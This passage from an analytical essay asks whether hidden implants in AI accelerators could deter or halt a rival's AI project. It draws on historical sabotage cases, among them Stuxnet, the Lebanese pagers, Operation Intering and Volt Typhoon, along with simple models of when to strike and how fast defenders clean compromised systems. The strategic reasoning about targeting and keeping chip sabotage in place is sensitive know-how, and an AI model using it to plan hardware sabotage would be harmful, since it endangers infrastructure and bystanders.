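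A former KGB officer, Vasily Pchelintsev, rejected the story in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He headed the KGB office in Tyumen, the region where the blast would likely have happened, and knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April. He said that builders had not weighed the pipe down in marshy ground or left a bend in it to allow for temperature changes, so it rose to the surface, expanded in the heat of the day, and snapped in the cold of the night. Workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

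Pchelintsev had an interest in denying that the CIA had fooled his service, but the dates also count against Reed's account. If Weiss first took his idea to Casey in January 1982, an April explosion would have left about three months for the CIA to alter the software, for the KGB to steal and install it, and for it to run normally for a while before failing. The Archive's autumn date would fit better, but nobody has produced evidence of an explosion then. Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, doubts both the cause and whether a massive explosion happened at all.

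The story is best treated as an allegation, and it would be a poor precedent even if true. The explosion Pchelintsev describes left one city without gas for a day and did not affect the pipeline that supplied Western Europe.

### Tampered chips for the Soviet bloc

A less famous scheme from the same years, Operation Intering, comes closer to hidden chip sabotage. In 2024, the journalist Zach Dorfman reported in Politico that the FBI had recruited an Austrian businessman in Silicon Valley to pose as a smuggler. Under the FBI's direction, he sold the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of chips and chip-making equipment, much of it faulty. Dorfman relied mainly on Rick Smith, the FBI agent who ran the operation, but also spoke to other former officials.

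The extracts in Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR* describe how the FBI deliberately varied its sabotage. Some goods never worked, some wore out early, and some precision tools were very slightly inaccurate. The FBI let other goods through untouched to keep the customers happy. One $400,000 order arrived as 6,000 pounds of sandbags. The buyers, Bulgarians working with East Germany and the Soviet Union, suspected so little at first that one Warsaw Pact capital held a parade in honour of the spies who had made the purchases.

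In Lux Capital's interview *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, Dorfman explained why working equipment was mixed with faulty equipment. Buyers would know at once if everything failed, but if too much of it worked, the FBI would be helping the country it meant to harm. His interviewer, Danny Crichton, gave the example of a buyer who throws away three bad devices and keeps one good one. The buyer has paid four times the price but has a device that it could not otherwise have bought.

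This problem is extreme for an implant that lies dormant until a crisis, because the chip has to work perfectly until then. A state that let 100,000 altered accelerators reach its rival would be supplying computing power to the project it feared. If the implants then failed in the crisis, the state would have been better off selling no chips at all.

Dorfman says sabotage did backfire in some cases. The journalist James Risen alleged that the CIA passed Iran nuclear designs with flaws so small that the designs helped the programme. The FBI agents also worried about harming bystanders, because they could not be sure where their goods went after crossing the Iron Curtain. A faulty chip might have ended up in a hospital.

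Intering ran for years, until the buyers became suspicious and the FBI had to stop. Dorfman thinks the sabotage partly explains why the Soviet Union never built a successful chip industry, though he says he is no expert on the subject. The Soviet industry was already far behind, so the sabotage may have made little difference. His explanation of why the operation lasted is more reliable. Chip-making tools are so exacting that buyers could blame poor results on their own staff or electricity supply.

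### Tampering and Stuxnet in Iran

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at high speed, and it bought many of the parts abroad through smugglers. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites a *New York Times* report that a foreign intelligence service tampered with power units Iran bought in Turkey, before Stuxnet became known. The damage was limited, and the claim depends on press reporting.

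The evidence for Stuxnet is much better. Stuxnet was malware in the plant's control systems rather than an altered part, but it too was hidden in equipment that Iran trusted. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version interfered with six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant and took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw nothing wrong. The Institute suggests that damaging only some of the machines may have kept the operators from becoming suspicious. Later versions changed the speed of the motors. Security researchers exposed Stuxnet in 2010, so it had stayed hidden for two to three years.

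In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or about 11.5 per cent of the peak of 8,692 that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had counted as installed in November 2009. Officials close to the agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 870 machines. At that rate, Iran would have lost roughly as many centrifuges in 14 months as Stuxnet destroyed. The loss was significant, but for a while an engineer could have blamed it on bad manufacturing.

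How much this delayed Iran is disputed. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, but the head of its atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that vigilant staff had prevented any harm. The inspectors' figures contradict Salehi. But they also show that Iran's production of enriched uranium sped up between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were failing, though it remained far below what the plant should have achieved.

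In February 2011 the same researchers concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped or even delayed the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. The Iran Times quotes them as saying that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack "may be more difficult to do than commonly perceived". Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that they still called the effect significant.

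One reason to think so is that Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had deployed about 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 to ordinary breakage, leaving enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Losing 1,000 more to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. So an attack can leave current output unchanged and still limit what the target can build later. A country that cannot easily buy more accelerators would face a similar loss.

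Some doubt remains about whether Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. In their 2010 paper, Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that the plant used the types of component that the malware looked for. They thought poor manufacturing might also explain the failures, though not why the centrifuges took so long to fail. They also point out that outsiders do not know what the attackers wanted. The attackers failed if they meant to destroy every centrifuge, but they may have succeeded for a time if they wanted a modest setback that was hard to detect. MIRI takes the 11 per cent figure as evidence that sabotage cannot stop a project, which assumes that the attackers were trying to damage the other 89 per cent as well.

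Stuxnet's design depended on hiding the attack, so a warning beforehand would have defeated its purpose. Its exposure doesn't seem to have deterred Iran either. Iran halted enrichment briefly in November 2010, perhaps to clean its computers, then resumed, and it was still building centrifuges ten years later. The sabotage also continued. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, followed by another explosion and a blackout in 2021.

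Iran's dependence on smugglers made sabotage harder to prevent. It had bought the devices that control its centrifuges' speed from several countries and changed suppliers more than once, but Siemens had stopped selling it the control computers that Stuxnet later attacked. A buyer in that position cannot ask the manufacturer to vouch for the goods, and neither could a country that obtained its accelerators by evading export controls.

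### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group that had been firing rockets at Israel for almost a year. Some of the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had made the devices with explosives inside and sold them to Hezbollah through companies it secretly controlled.

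This is the best documented of the cases. JNS's *Netanyahu confirms Israel behind Hezbollah pager blasts* reported that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, admitted responsibility some weeks later. Two retired Mossad agents then described the operation on television, in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. CBS News reported about 30 dead, including two children, and around 3,000 injured. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, later reported at least 51 dead.

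The radios had been in place much longer than the pagers. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them, according to CBS News, and The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* (2024) dates the first sales to 2015. The sabotage therefore stayed hidden for about nine years, which is probably longer than most data centres keep an accelerator. But sabotage is easier to miss in a stored radio than in an accelerator, which engineers run around the clock and investigate when it fails.

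A chip saboteur must either guess who will buy a given chip or alter the chips sold to everyone. Mossad also avoided this choice, because it made the pagers for a single customer and discouraged other people who wanted to buy them. Nobody could limit a popular accelerator to one customer in this way.

Israel made no threat beforehand. Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) cites a former Israeli official who said the intelligence services had planned to use the pagers as a surprise opening blow in an all-out war. The Israeli army describes the same purpose in Fabian's *IDF says it helped plan exploding pager operation*. Israel did not tell even the United States what it was about to do.

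### Using it before losing it

Israel attacked when it did because it thought Hezbollah was about to find the explosives. An American official told Axios that it was "a use it or lose it moment". In an April 2025 speech, transcribed in JNS's *Full remarks* (2025), Netanyahu says he learned that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning, and that the scan might take only a day. He ordered the attack at once, about three weeks earlier than planned.

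Israel had earlier feared that Hezbollah would discover the explosives, and reportedly used open violence to keep them secret. According to the *New York Times* investigation summarised by The Times of Israel, Israel killed a Hezbollah technician in a drone strike in 2024 because he suspected that the radios contained explosives. Netanyahu says that Israel also bombed a scanner before Hezbollah could use it, and killed its operator.

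One report, Bob's (2024) *Hezbollah beeper blasts*, gives a different account of the timing, citing sources who said that no sudden discovery had determined the date. Netanyahu's later account carries more weight because it is an official admission and matches what American and Israeli officials had separately told reporters. But Netanyahu was also defending his own record in a public argument over who deserved credit.

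That argument shows how hard it is to choose when to use hidden sabotage. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time, later said that Israel could have used the devices earlier. The head of Mossad, David Barnea, replied in a speech reported by Israel National News that only 500 pagers had reached Lebanon before the war began in October 2023, and that ten times as many exploded a year later. Waiting made the attack far bigger, but it also gave Hezbollah a year to examine a pager. Israel Hayom's *You can't win wars with toys* (2025) reports that advisers were still split in September 2024, and that Netanyahu sided with Barnea against two others.

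Attacking early also had drawbacks. Mossad had designed the radios to fit vests that fighters wear in battle, and Israel Hayom says that only hundreds of communication devices exploded alongside the thousands of pagers. If that is right, the great majority of the 16,000 radios did not explode. The army also lost three weeks it had meant to spend preparing for war.

A simple calculation shows when a state should use a hidden capability early. Let *N* be the value of using it now, *L* the value of using it later at the best moment, and *h* the chance that the target finds it in the meantime and makes it worthless. Using it now is better when

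*h* > 1 − *N* / *L*.

If using the sabotage now would achieve 80 per cent as much as waiting, the state should act once it puts the chance of discovery above 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 90 per cent if acting now would achieve only 10 per cent as much. Israel was already fighting Hezbollah and planned to invade within weeks, so acting immediately would achieve nearly as much as waiting, and a fairly small risk of discovery was enough to justify it.

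For AI chips, the pressure depends on what the saboteur wants. A government that only wants to stop a recursion gains little by disabling its rival's accelerators before one has begun, and might start a conflict. For that government *N* may be negative, and it should accept losing the implants. A government that is also trying to win the race would value a year's delay to its rival at any time, so it could easily decide to strike if it expected the implants to be discovered.

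In the second case, the implants would undermine any threat they were meant to support. The only new thing Hezbollah did in mid-September, compared with previous months, was send three pagers to be scanned. A rival that had respected every red line could similarly lose its data centres because its engineers had sent a faulty chip to a laboratory. That would harm crisis stability and remove much of the reason to comply. The saboteur would be relying on intelligence about the engineers' activities, and could mistake a routine repair for the start of a search.

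### Attack and delay, with little sign of deterrence

The table leaves out the pipeline explosion, since it is uncertain whether sabotage caused one.

| Case | Time hidden | Effect | How it ended | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell goods | Never detected, says Weiss | Faulty chips, turbines and plans, on an unknown scale | Western governments broke up the KGB's network | Memoir by a participant |
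| Operation Intering | Several years | Millions of dollars spent on unreliable goods | Buyers became suspicious | Investigative reporting with a named FBI source |
| Stuxnet | Two to three years | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Researchers exposed it | Analysis of the code, inspectors' data, partial Iranian admission |
| Lebanese pagers and radios | About one year and nine years | About 3,000 injured and at least 30 dead | Israel used them, fearing discovery | Official admission |

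None of these saboteurs threatened the target with the hidden sabotage beforehand, and each behaved as though secrecy was worth more than any threat. The American operations and Stuxnet were meant to cause delay and waste, and they worked only while the victims blamed themselves or their suppliers. The devices in Lebanon were weapons for a surprise attack.

Sabotage could still deter people after it is exposed, and the Lebanese case is the most likely example. One of the Mossad agents, who used the name Gabriel, told CBS News that the wounded were walking proof of "don't mess with us". The other, Michael, said that Israel could not use pagers again but that its enemies would have to keep guessing what came next. He also said that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners the day after the attack. Israeli and American officials told Axios that Hezbollah might hold back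 for a while in case there were more breaches it did not know about.

Hezbollah at first promised revenge and kept fighting. It accepted a ceasefire in late November, but by then Israel had invaded Lebanon, bombed much of Hezbollah's missile stock and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Gabriel calls the pagers the tipping point of the war. They may well have been, but that would make them a successful opening attack, and nobody can tell how much fear of more hidden devices added to the effect of the bombs. Fear of air conditioners is also too general to deter much, because people don't know what they should stop doing.

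There is stronger evidence that targets respond by checking their equipment, and much of the checking came before the sabotage was exposed. Hezbollah's technician had doubts about the radios, and Hezbollah sent pagers to Iran while they still seemed to work. The Soviet bloc's buyers eventually grew suspicious of the Austrian. Another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told The Moscow Times that his service thoroughly checked everything it bought secretly, though Weiss's account suggests the checks missed a good deal. Ahmadinejad said Iranian experts had taken steps to prevent another cyberattack, but a different kind of sabotage still reached Natanz.

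Exposing sabotage also shows others how it was done. Albright and his co-authors warned that Stuxnet had spread well beyond Iran and that hostile states might reuse its code against American power grids. After Netanyahu's speech, the Israeli opposition leader, Yair Lapid, accused him of endangering future operations by revealing Mossad's methods. Netanyahu was describing devices that had already exploded, whereas a state that revealed unused implants in its rival's chips would give away far more.

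### The cases nobody hears about

These operations are a biased sample. The public learns of hidden sabotage when somebody uses it, when the target finds it and says so, or when a participant talks. If a saboteur never uses the altered equipment and the owner throws it away, there may be no record of the sabotage.

Suppose states carry out ten such operations. Four end in attacks that become public. In five, the sabotage fails when triggered, or the equipment is retired before anyone uses the sabotage. In the last, one government privately warns another, which backs down, and both keep quiet. An outside observer would see only the four attacks, and so might overestimate how reliably hidden sabotage works and underestimate its usefulness as a threat.

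The bias is probably smaller for the Cold War. Dorfman says that some of the retired FBI agents he met had waited their whole careers for somebody to ask about their work. Weiss and Reed were also keen to publicize their successes. If American officials had used sabotaged equipment to make the Soviet Union back down, one of them would probably have said so in the forty years since, so the lack of any such account is modest evidence that it did not happen.

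The lack of reported sabotage from recent years is much weaker evidence that none occurred. In August 2024, the public record showed no sign of Hezbollah's 16,000 sabotaged radios, although some of them had been in Lebanon since 2015.

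## Past secret capabilities that were revealed or discovered

The saboteurs in those operations kept quiet until they struck, so there is little evidence from them about how a rival reacts to a secret capability that still works. There is more evidence from cases in which the target learned something about a capability before anyone had used it against them in a war. Spies betrayed two American capabilities during the Cold War, and the Pentagon partly revealed a third. More recently, newspapers and security agencies have exposed hidden access to power grids and water systems. None of these cases involves altered chips.

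### Tracking Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying lines of microphones on the seabed to listen for Soviet submarines. The network, known as SOSUS, could detect a noisy submarine from very far away and guide patrol planes and American attack submarines towards it. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet missile submarine from behind, where the Soviet crew could hear least. If war came, American commanders hoped to sink the missile submarines before they fired.

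The tracking depended on Soviet submarines being loud. Green and Long explain that American leaders kept it secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would otherwise make its submarines quieter. To help keep the secret in their daily work, navy crews chasing a submarine that SOSUS had found would only listen, without sending out sonar pulses, and they often practised on diesel fishing trawlers, which sound much like some submarines.

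John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold documents to the KGB starting in the late 1960s. Soviet leaders learned from them how easily the Americans could find Soviet submarines. The FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985.

Soviet captains could make their submarines harder to find just by changing how they sailed. According to USS Nautilus, a submarine museum's website, they stayed close to large merchant ships to mask their sound and ran less machinery in waters where SOSUS was likely to detect them. Building quieter submarines took much longer. American engineers had predicted that the Delta class of missile submarine would be quiet by 1976, and lost some credibility when it wasn't. The Victor III, the first Soviet submarine to surprise the U.S. Navy with how quiet it was, entered service in 1978, about ten years after Walker began spying. The Akula, which was nearly as quiet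 as American submarines, followed in the mid-1980s.

The delay had fairly ordinary causes. A quiet submarine requires careful work on every pump and mounting, and Soviet shipyards belonged to powerful ministries that the navy could not easily pressure. Existing Soviet submarines mostly stayed loud. Green and Long say that once the countermeasures arrived, the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

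Soviet leaders seem to have readily believed what they learned. A leak can convince a rival when an announcement would not, because a government may announce a secret weapon as a bluff, but it was evidently trying to hide documents that a spy had to steal.

By the late 1970s the Soviet navy had changed how it used its submarines, keeping most of its missile submarines in protected waters near home, which Western analysts called bastions, and using many of its best attack submarines to guard them. Walker's documents were probably not the only reason for the change. Delta submarines, which entered service in 1973, carried missiles that could reach the United States from Arctic waters, and Holmes thinks this let the Soviet Union act on a preference for defence that it already had.

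American intelligence analysts could not explain the change until Walker's arrest. Washington did not know that its tracking had caused it, so it could not use that influence to ask for anything. A rival that secretly discovered implants in its accelerators might similarly become more cautious, but the saboteur would not know that the rival had found them, or be able to tell it what conduct would keep the chips safe.

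By the 1980s the United States had less to lose by being open. At least three times in the decade, the navy sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Soviet leaders, and in 1986 its top admiral publicly described plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. The Soviet navy prepared as though the plan would work, although outside analysts doubted it would because the water there was shallow and Soviet submarines were getting quieter.

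These demonstrations showed how many submarines the Americans had and how quickly they could move, but not how good their sonar was. The navy could also repeat the demonstrations whenever it liked, whereas a state cannot trigger its implants as a demonstration and then keep them for later use.

### CANOPY WING

CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme for disrupting Soviet command and communications. According to documents that reached East German intelligence, it included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not strike back, and to use computer-generated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Green and Long think hiding the programme was an easy decision, because it could have been very valuable in a war and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if it had learned of them.

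Gartzke and Lindsay say only that the documents allegedly came from a source in NATO. *James Hall* (Rijmenants, 2020) identifies the seller as Hall, an American army analyst at a listening station in West Berlin who began working for the KGB in 1982 and later sold secrets to East Germany as well. Rijmenants is an amateur historian, but a report from the time partly supports his account. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) cited a *New York Times* story that Hall had made one programme useless after the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The programme was meant to exploit weak links in Soviet communications. That sounds like CANOPY WING, though the newspaper did not name it. The Soviet Union and East Germany paid Hall about $300,000 for everything he gave them.

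Green and Long say the Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If Hall was the source, the fix took at most about four years, compared with ten for the first really quiet submarine. A likely explanation is that the Soviet Union could repair a communications system in place but had to build new submarines. Its general competence can't explain the difference, because both leaks reached the same government.

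Until the FBI arrested Hall in December 1988, American commanders may have been relying on a method of attack that no longer worked. If a crisis had occurred in 1987, they might have been more willing to strike because they expected to silence a command system that the Soviet Union had already repaired.

The leak also had no obvious deterrent effect. Soviet officers would see documents about blocking communications before an attack as preparations for a first strike, and the documents contained no promise that the Soviet Union would be safe if it behaved in a certain way. The KGB had been looking for signs of a surprise NATO attack since 1981, and these papers can only have made it more nervous. A rival that stole a plan for disabling its accelerators might likewise assume that the attack was coming whatever it did, if the plan mentioned no red line.

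### Stealth aircraft

The United States handled stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect by radar, more deliberately. Mahnken notes that American stealth research began in public before the government classified it. Soviet intelligence therefore knew there was something to look for, and in the 1980s American officials tried to control what it found.

Green and Long report that in 1986 an American air force officer helped trap a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information about stealth. The Americans learned from the attaché's interests what the Soviet Union did not yet know. The trap was part of the deception that Green and Long credit with showing Moscow that stealth worked while hiding how it worked.

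Their best evidence is a CIA assessment from 1988. The agency concluded that what the Soviet Union had learned about stealth helped it anticipate future threats and perhaps direct its research, but found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The Pentagon didn't show the public its F-117 and B-2 aircraft until November of that year, so the assessment is evidence that a partial leak did little damage over several years, but not evidence about the effects of the public unveiling.

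An article in War on the Rocks argues that disclosure can make adversaries doubt their own forces and waste money, and it counts the unveiling of both aircraft as a success. This may be right, but the Soviet Union collapsed three years later, for many other reasons, leaving little time to observe its response. Green and Long say only that partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

Stealth was exposed more fully in 1999, when a Serbian air-defence unit shot down an F-117 with a missile system that the Soviet Union had designed around 1960. The United States has kept flying stealth aircraft because one lucky or skilful shot did not make them visible to every radar. The exposure made stealth less valuable but still useful, partly because a country that wants to defeat it has to improve its radar and missiles over a large area.

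A saboteur might try to copy the deception by letting a rival's spies steal papers that describe compromised chips correctly in outline but wrongly in detail. The rival might well believe the papers, but it would have thousands of the suspect accelerators on which to check them, whereas Soviet engineers had no F-117 to test.

### American access to Russia's power grid

In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in the *New York Times* that the United States was placing potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid. They also called the malware "implants", but it was software in control networks, not something built into hardware. They wrote that American hackers had been probing the grid since at least 2012 and had recently become much more aggressive. Officials told them the aim was partly to warn Russia and partly to be ready for a major conflict.

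The story looks like a partial disclosure. The National Security Council told the newspaper it had no security objection to publication, and the reporters suggested that the United States may have wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions. Russian readers learned roughly what the United States could reach, but not which power stations or how.

As a threat, though, the disclosure was badly muddled. President Donald Trump said the same day that the story was untrue and accused the newspaper of something close to treason. The article reported that officials had avoided briefing him in detail because they feared he would cancel the operation or mention it to foreigners. Mahnken argues that a state trying to influence a competitor by revealing capabilities needs a channel that the competitor finds credible, but in this case the sources were anonymous officials, and the president, who alone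 could order the capability's use, denied that it existed.

Russia's public response did not make clear whether it believed the report. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called cyberwar against Russia a hypothetical possibility and said Russian agencies were already fending off foreign attacks on important parts of the economy. The report gave Russian engineers a reason to search, but there is no public record of what they found or how long they took.

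It is also hard to say whether Russia behaved differently after the report. Within about a year, its intelligence services had got into American government networks through SolarWinds software, so the report did not deter spying. Russia has not caused a known blackout in the United States, although the US government had accused it in 2018 of getting into American energy networks. Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and Gartzke and Lindsay describe the 2015 attack as a stronger state cautiously probing a weaker one. We would expect this pattern if Russia feared American retaliation. But the United States could retaliate in many other ways, including with nuclear weapons, so its access to the Russian grid may not have made the difference.

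### Volt Typhoon

China probably provides the best example of a state using hidden access as a threat. In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and its allies exposed a group of Chinese state hackers, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, inside American infrastructure networks, including some on Guam. Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) reports that the hackers particularly targeted transport hubs and water utilities but had disrupted nothing so far. According to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*, American intelligence agencies linked the group to China's military and thought it wanted to be able to launch swift, destructive attacks in a future conflict.

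This access resembles a chip implant in the ways that matter for deterrence. The hackers put it in place before a crisis, it is useless for making money, and the owner can remove it once it is found. Unlike with an implant, the hackers can then try to get back in.

Removal has been slow. In January 2024, eight months after the exposure, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the group's malware from hundreds of small routers that the hackers were using to disguise the source of their traffic. The department warned that restarting a router without taking other precautions could leave it open to reinfection. The next month, American agencies revealed that the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, so they left little for a search to find. Many targets were also small,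 and few of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems employ people who could spot a Chinese military hacker.

Chinese officials at first denied involvement in the intrusions into U.S. infrastructure. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* notes that they had usually blamed a criminal group. In December 2024, at a private meeting in Geneva with officials of the outgoing Biden administration, they reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan instead.

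Everything publicly known about this exchange comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the report's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", although most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. According to The Tribune, a former official told the *Journal* that the Americans also took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. SecurityWeek says they concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from getting involved. Other listeners might have read less into the remarks, and the anonymous sources may have had reasons to make China sound threatening.

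China kept the access secret for years and, if the Americans understood correctly, hinted at a threat only 19 months after defenders found it. By then a hint gave away little, since the Americans were already searching. The threat was also easy to believe without further proof, because American agencies had found the access themselves.

A saboteur could do the same with chips. If a rival found implants in some of its accelerators, the saboteur would gain little more from silence and could use the discovery to back a threat it could not make before. The threat would work only if the rival thought other implants remained, and a saboteur that knew it had none left would have every reason to pretend otherwise.

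We can't yet tell whether the warning worked, because it was meant to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan and no such war has started. The United States has not abandoned Taiwan, and in December 2025 it approved arms sales to the island worth about $11 billion, though China may not have been trying to prevent arms sales. American officials clearly took the access seriously, and their visible response was to look harder for the hackers.

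### Announcing a capability but not its method

A hypothetical case from cryptography suggests how someone could convincingly announce a secret capability without explaining it. Suppose a company finds a mathematical weakness in some of the encryption that protects the internet. It tells its government first, then announces the discovery without naming the algorithm or publishing the method. This would not be deterrence, because the company is warning defenders and isn't threatening anyone.

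Outsiders who never saw the mathematics would still have good reason to believe the company if a respected security agency checked the work and confirmed that the weakness was real. This confirmation would raise *a*, the probability in the earlier calculation that the announcement is true, without revealing the method.

A state with implants would struggle to find such a witness. A rival would not trust the saboteur's allies, and a neutral country that inspected the implants would learn how to sabotage chips. The saboteur would also have to trust that country not to tell the rival what it learned.

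Withholding the method would not hold back countermeasures either. Banks and governments could start moving to a different kind of encryption at once, because they do not need to understand a flaw to replace the system that contains it, provided that a sound replacement exists. Likewise, a government that heard a credible but vague claim about its accelerators could start buying different ones without knowing what was wrong with the old ones, though it would have difficulty finding a supplier it trusted more.

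### When access survives disclosure

The cases differ a good deal in how long the capability lasted after the target learned of it.

| Capability | How the target learned | What the target had to change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine tracking | A spy | Its submarines | About ten years for the first very quiet one |
| CANOPY WING | Probably a spy | Its command and communications systems | Perhaps up to four years |
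| Stealth aircraft | Espionage and planned disclosure | Its radar and missiles | No countermeasure known by 1988 |
| Russian grid access | A newspaper | Compromised networks | Not public |
| Volt Typhoon | Its own and allied investigators | Thousands of possible networks | Unfinished nine months after exposure |

The times are approximate, and those for the Cold War depend on when Soviet leaders read and understood what their spies had sent. Still, they fit Green and Long's theory that a state can more safely reveal a capability when its adversary will be slow to respond. They also suggest that hidden access can persist after it is discovered, because the system's owner may take a long time to remove it, may fail to find all of it, or may remove it only for the attacker to return.

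A simple model shows how much these matter. Suppose that defenders clean a share *r* of the compromised systems each month, and that the attacker gets into a share *g* of the clean ones. In the long run, the share of systems still compromised settles at

*g* / (*g* + *r*).

Suppose every system starts out compromised, defenders clean 20 per cent of the compromised systems each month, and the attacker regains 5 per cent of the clean ones. About 23 per cent of systems would still be compromised after a year, and the share would never fall below 20 per cent. If the attacker could not return, about 7 per cent would still be compromised after a year, and the share would keep falling. If the attacker could not return but 10 per cent of the systems contained something that no search could find, about 16 per cent would still be compromised after a year, and the share would never fall below 10 per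 cent.

Volt Typhoon probably benefits from all three. It has many poorly defended targets, its methods leave few traces, and its hackers can steal another password if they lose one.

For chips already installed, *g* is close to zero. Once an owner has taken an altered accelerator out of service, the saboteur can't get back into it. The saboteur's best hope is that the replacement is altered too, but the owner, now suspicious, chooses where to buy it. A country limited by export controls to one source of advanced accelerators might have to take the risk that the replacement is also altered. Most others could at least switch some of their orders.

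Slow removal helps chip implants more, but comparing them with submarines and water systems makes them look like a stronger deterrent than they are. If hackers are inside 100 water utilities and defenders clean 90, the people served by the other ten can still lose their water. An AI project, however, doesn't need every chip to be safe, only enough of them in one place.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 suspect accelerators and can replace 5,000 a month. Replacing them all would take 20 months, so some implants would remain in place for well over a year after disclosure. But if the company's most dangerous project needs 30,000 accelerators, it could run that project entirely on new chips after six months and use the 70,000 old ones to serve customers. The implants would then no longer threaten the project, although most of them would still be in place and working.

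Six months could be valuable in a crisis, but it would be a weak basis for a lasting regime like MAIM. The rival could begin replacing its chips the day it heard the threat, and a new project could use trusted chips from the start.

The remaining possibility is incomplete removal, which could make the threat last much longer. If the company cannot tell an altered accelerator from a sound one, it can't be sure that its 30,000 new chips are any safer than the old ones, and it would have to weigh the chance of failure each time it starts a project. If it can test its chips reliably, or has a supplier it trusts, an announced implant is a threat only until it replaces the affected chips.

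## Whether chip implants could reliably stop an AI project

Implants can support a threat only if they would work when used. When Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, they are referring to cyberattacks and missile strikes, not implants. To stop a project, altered chips would have to be installed there when the saboteur needed them, provide enough of the project's computing power, and halt its work for long enough to matter. The saboteur would also need good reason to expect all this without having tried it. Nobody has published a test of implants against a large AI cluster, but AI companies have published a good deal about how their clusters handle accidental chip failures, and researchers have tested whether inspectors can find altered chips.

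### Getting altered chips into the right project

Accelerators stay in use for years, which helps a saboteur who has to act early. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and so keeps them for several years. But OpenAI's fleet grows so fast that older chips soon make up little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 103,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator) at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If somebody had altered every chip OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, those chips would have provided only about 6 per cent of its computing power two years later. Chips in use at the end of 2024 would have provided 22 per cent a year later.

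The saboteur would therefore have to alter each new generation of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's B300 already brought in most of the company's AI chip revenue, while the H100 brought in less than a tenth. If the saboteur missed one generation, the fastest chips could be left unaltered, and a company would probably want those for its most important project.

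It is also hard to predict which laboratory will use a chip, so a chip altered to slow one could end up being used by another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

China is harder still to target. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. In every known case the chips went through middlemen, so an American manufacturer could not have known which of its chips would end up in China.

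Altering every chip of a given model would solve this problem, but most of the altered chips would go to the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including what China makes itself. If altered chips spread in the same proportions, American data centres would receive at least seven times as much compromised computing power as Chinese ones. The American government would be hiding a weakness in its own AI industry that China might learn to exploit.

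### Disabling enough of the fleet

To stop an AI project, a saboteur has to leave its owner with too few working chips. A single failure only interrupts training. In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, every GPU has to work at the same time, so one failure among 100,000 halts the whole run. Engineers then remove the faulty machine and restart.

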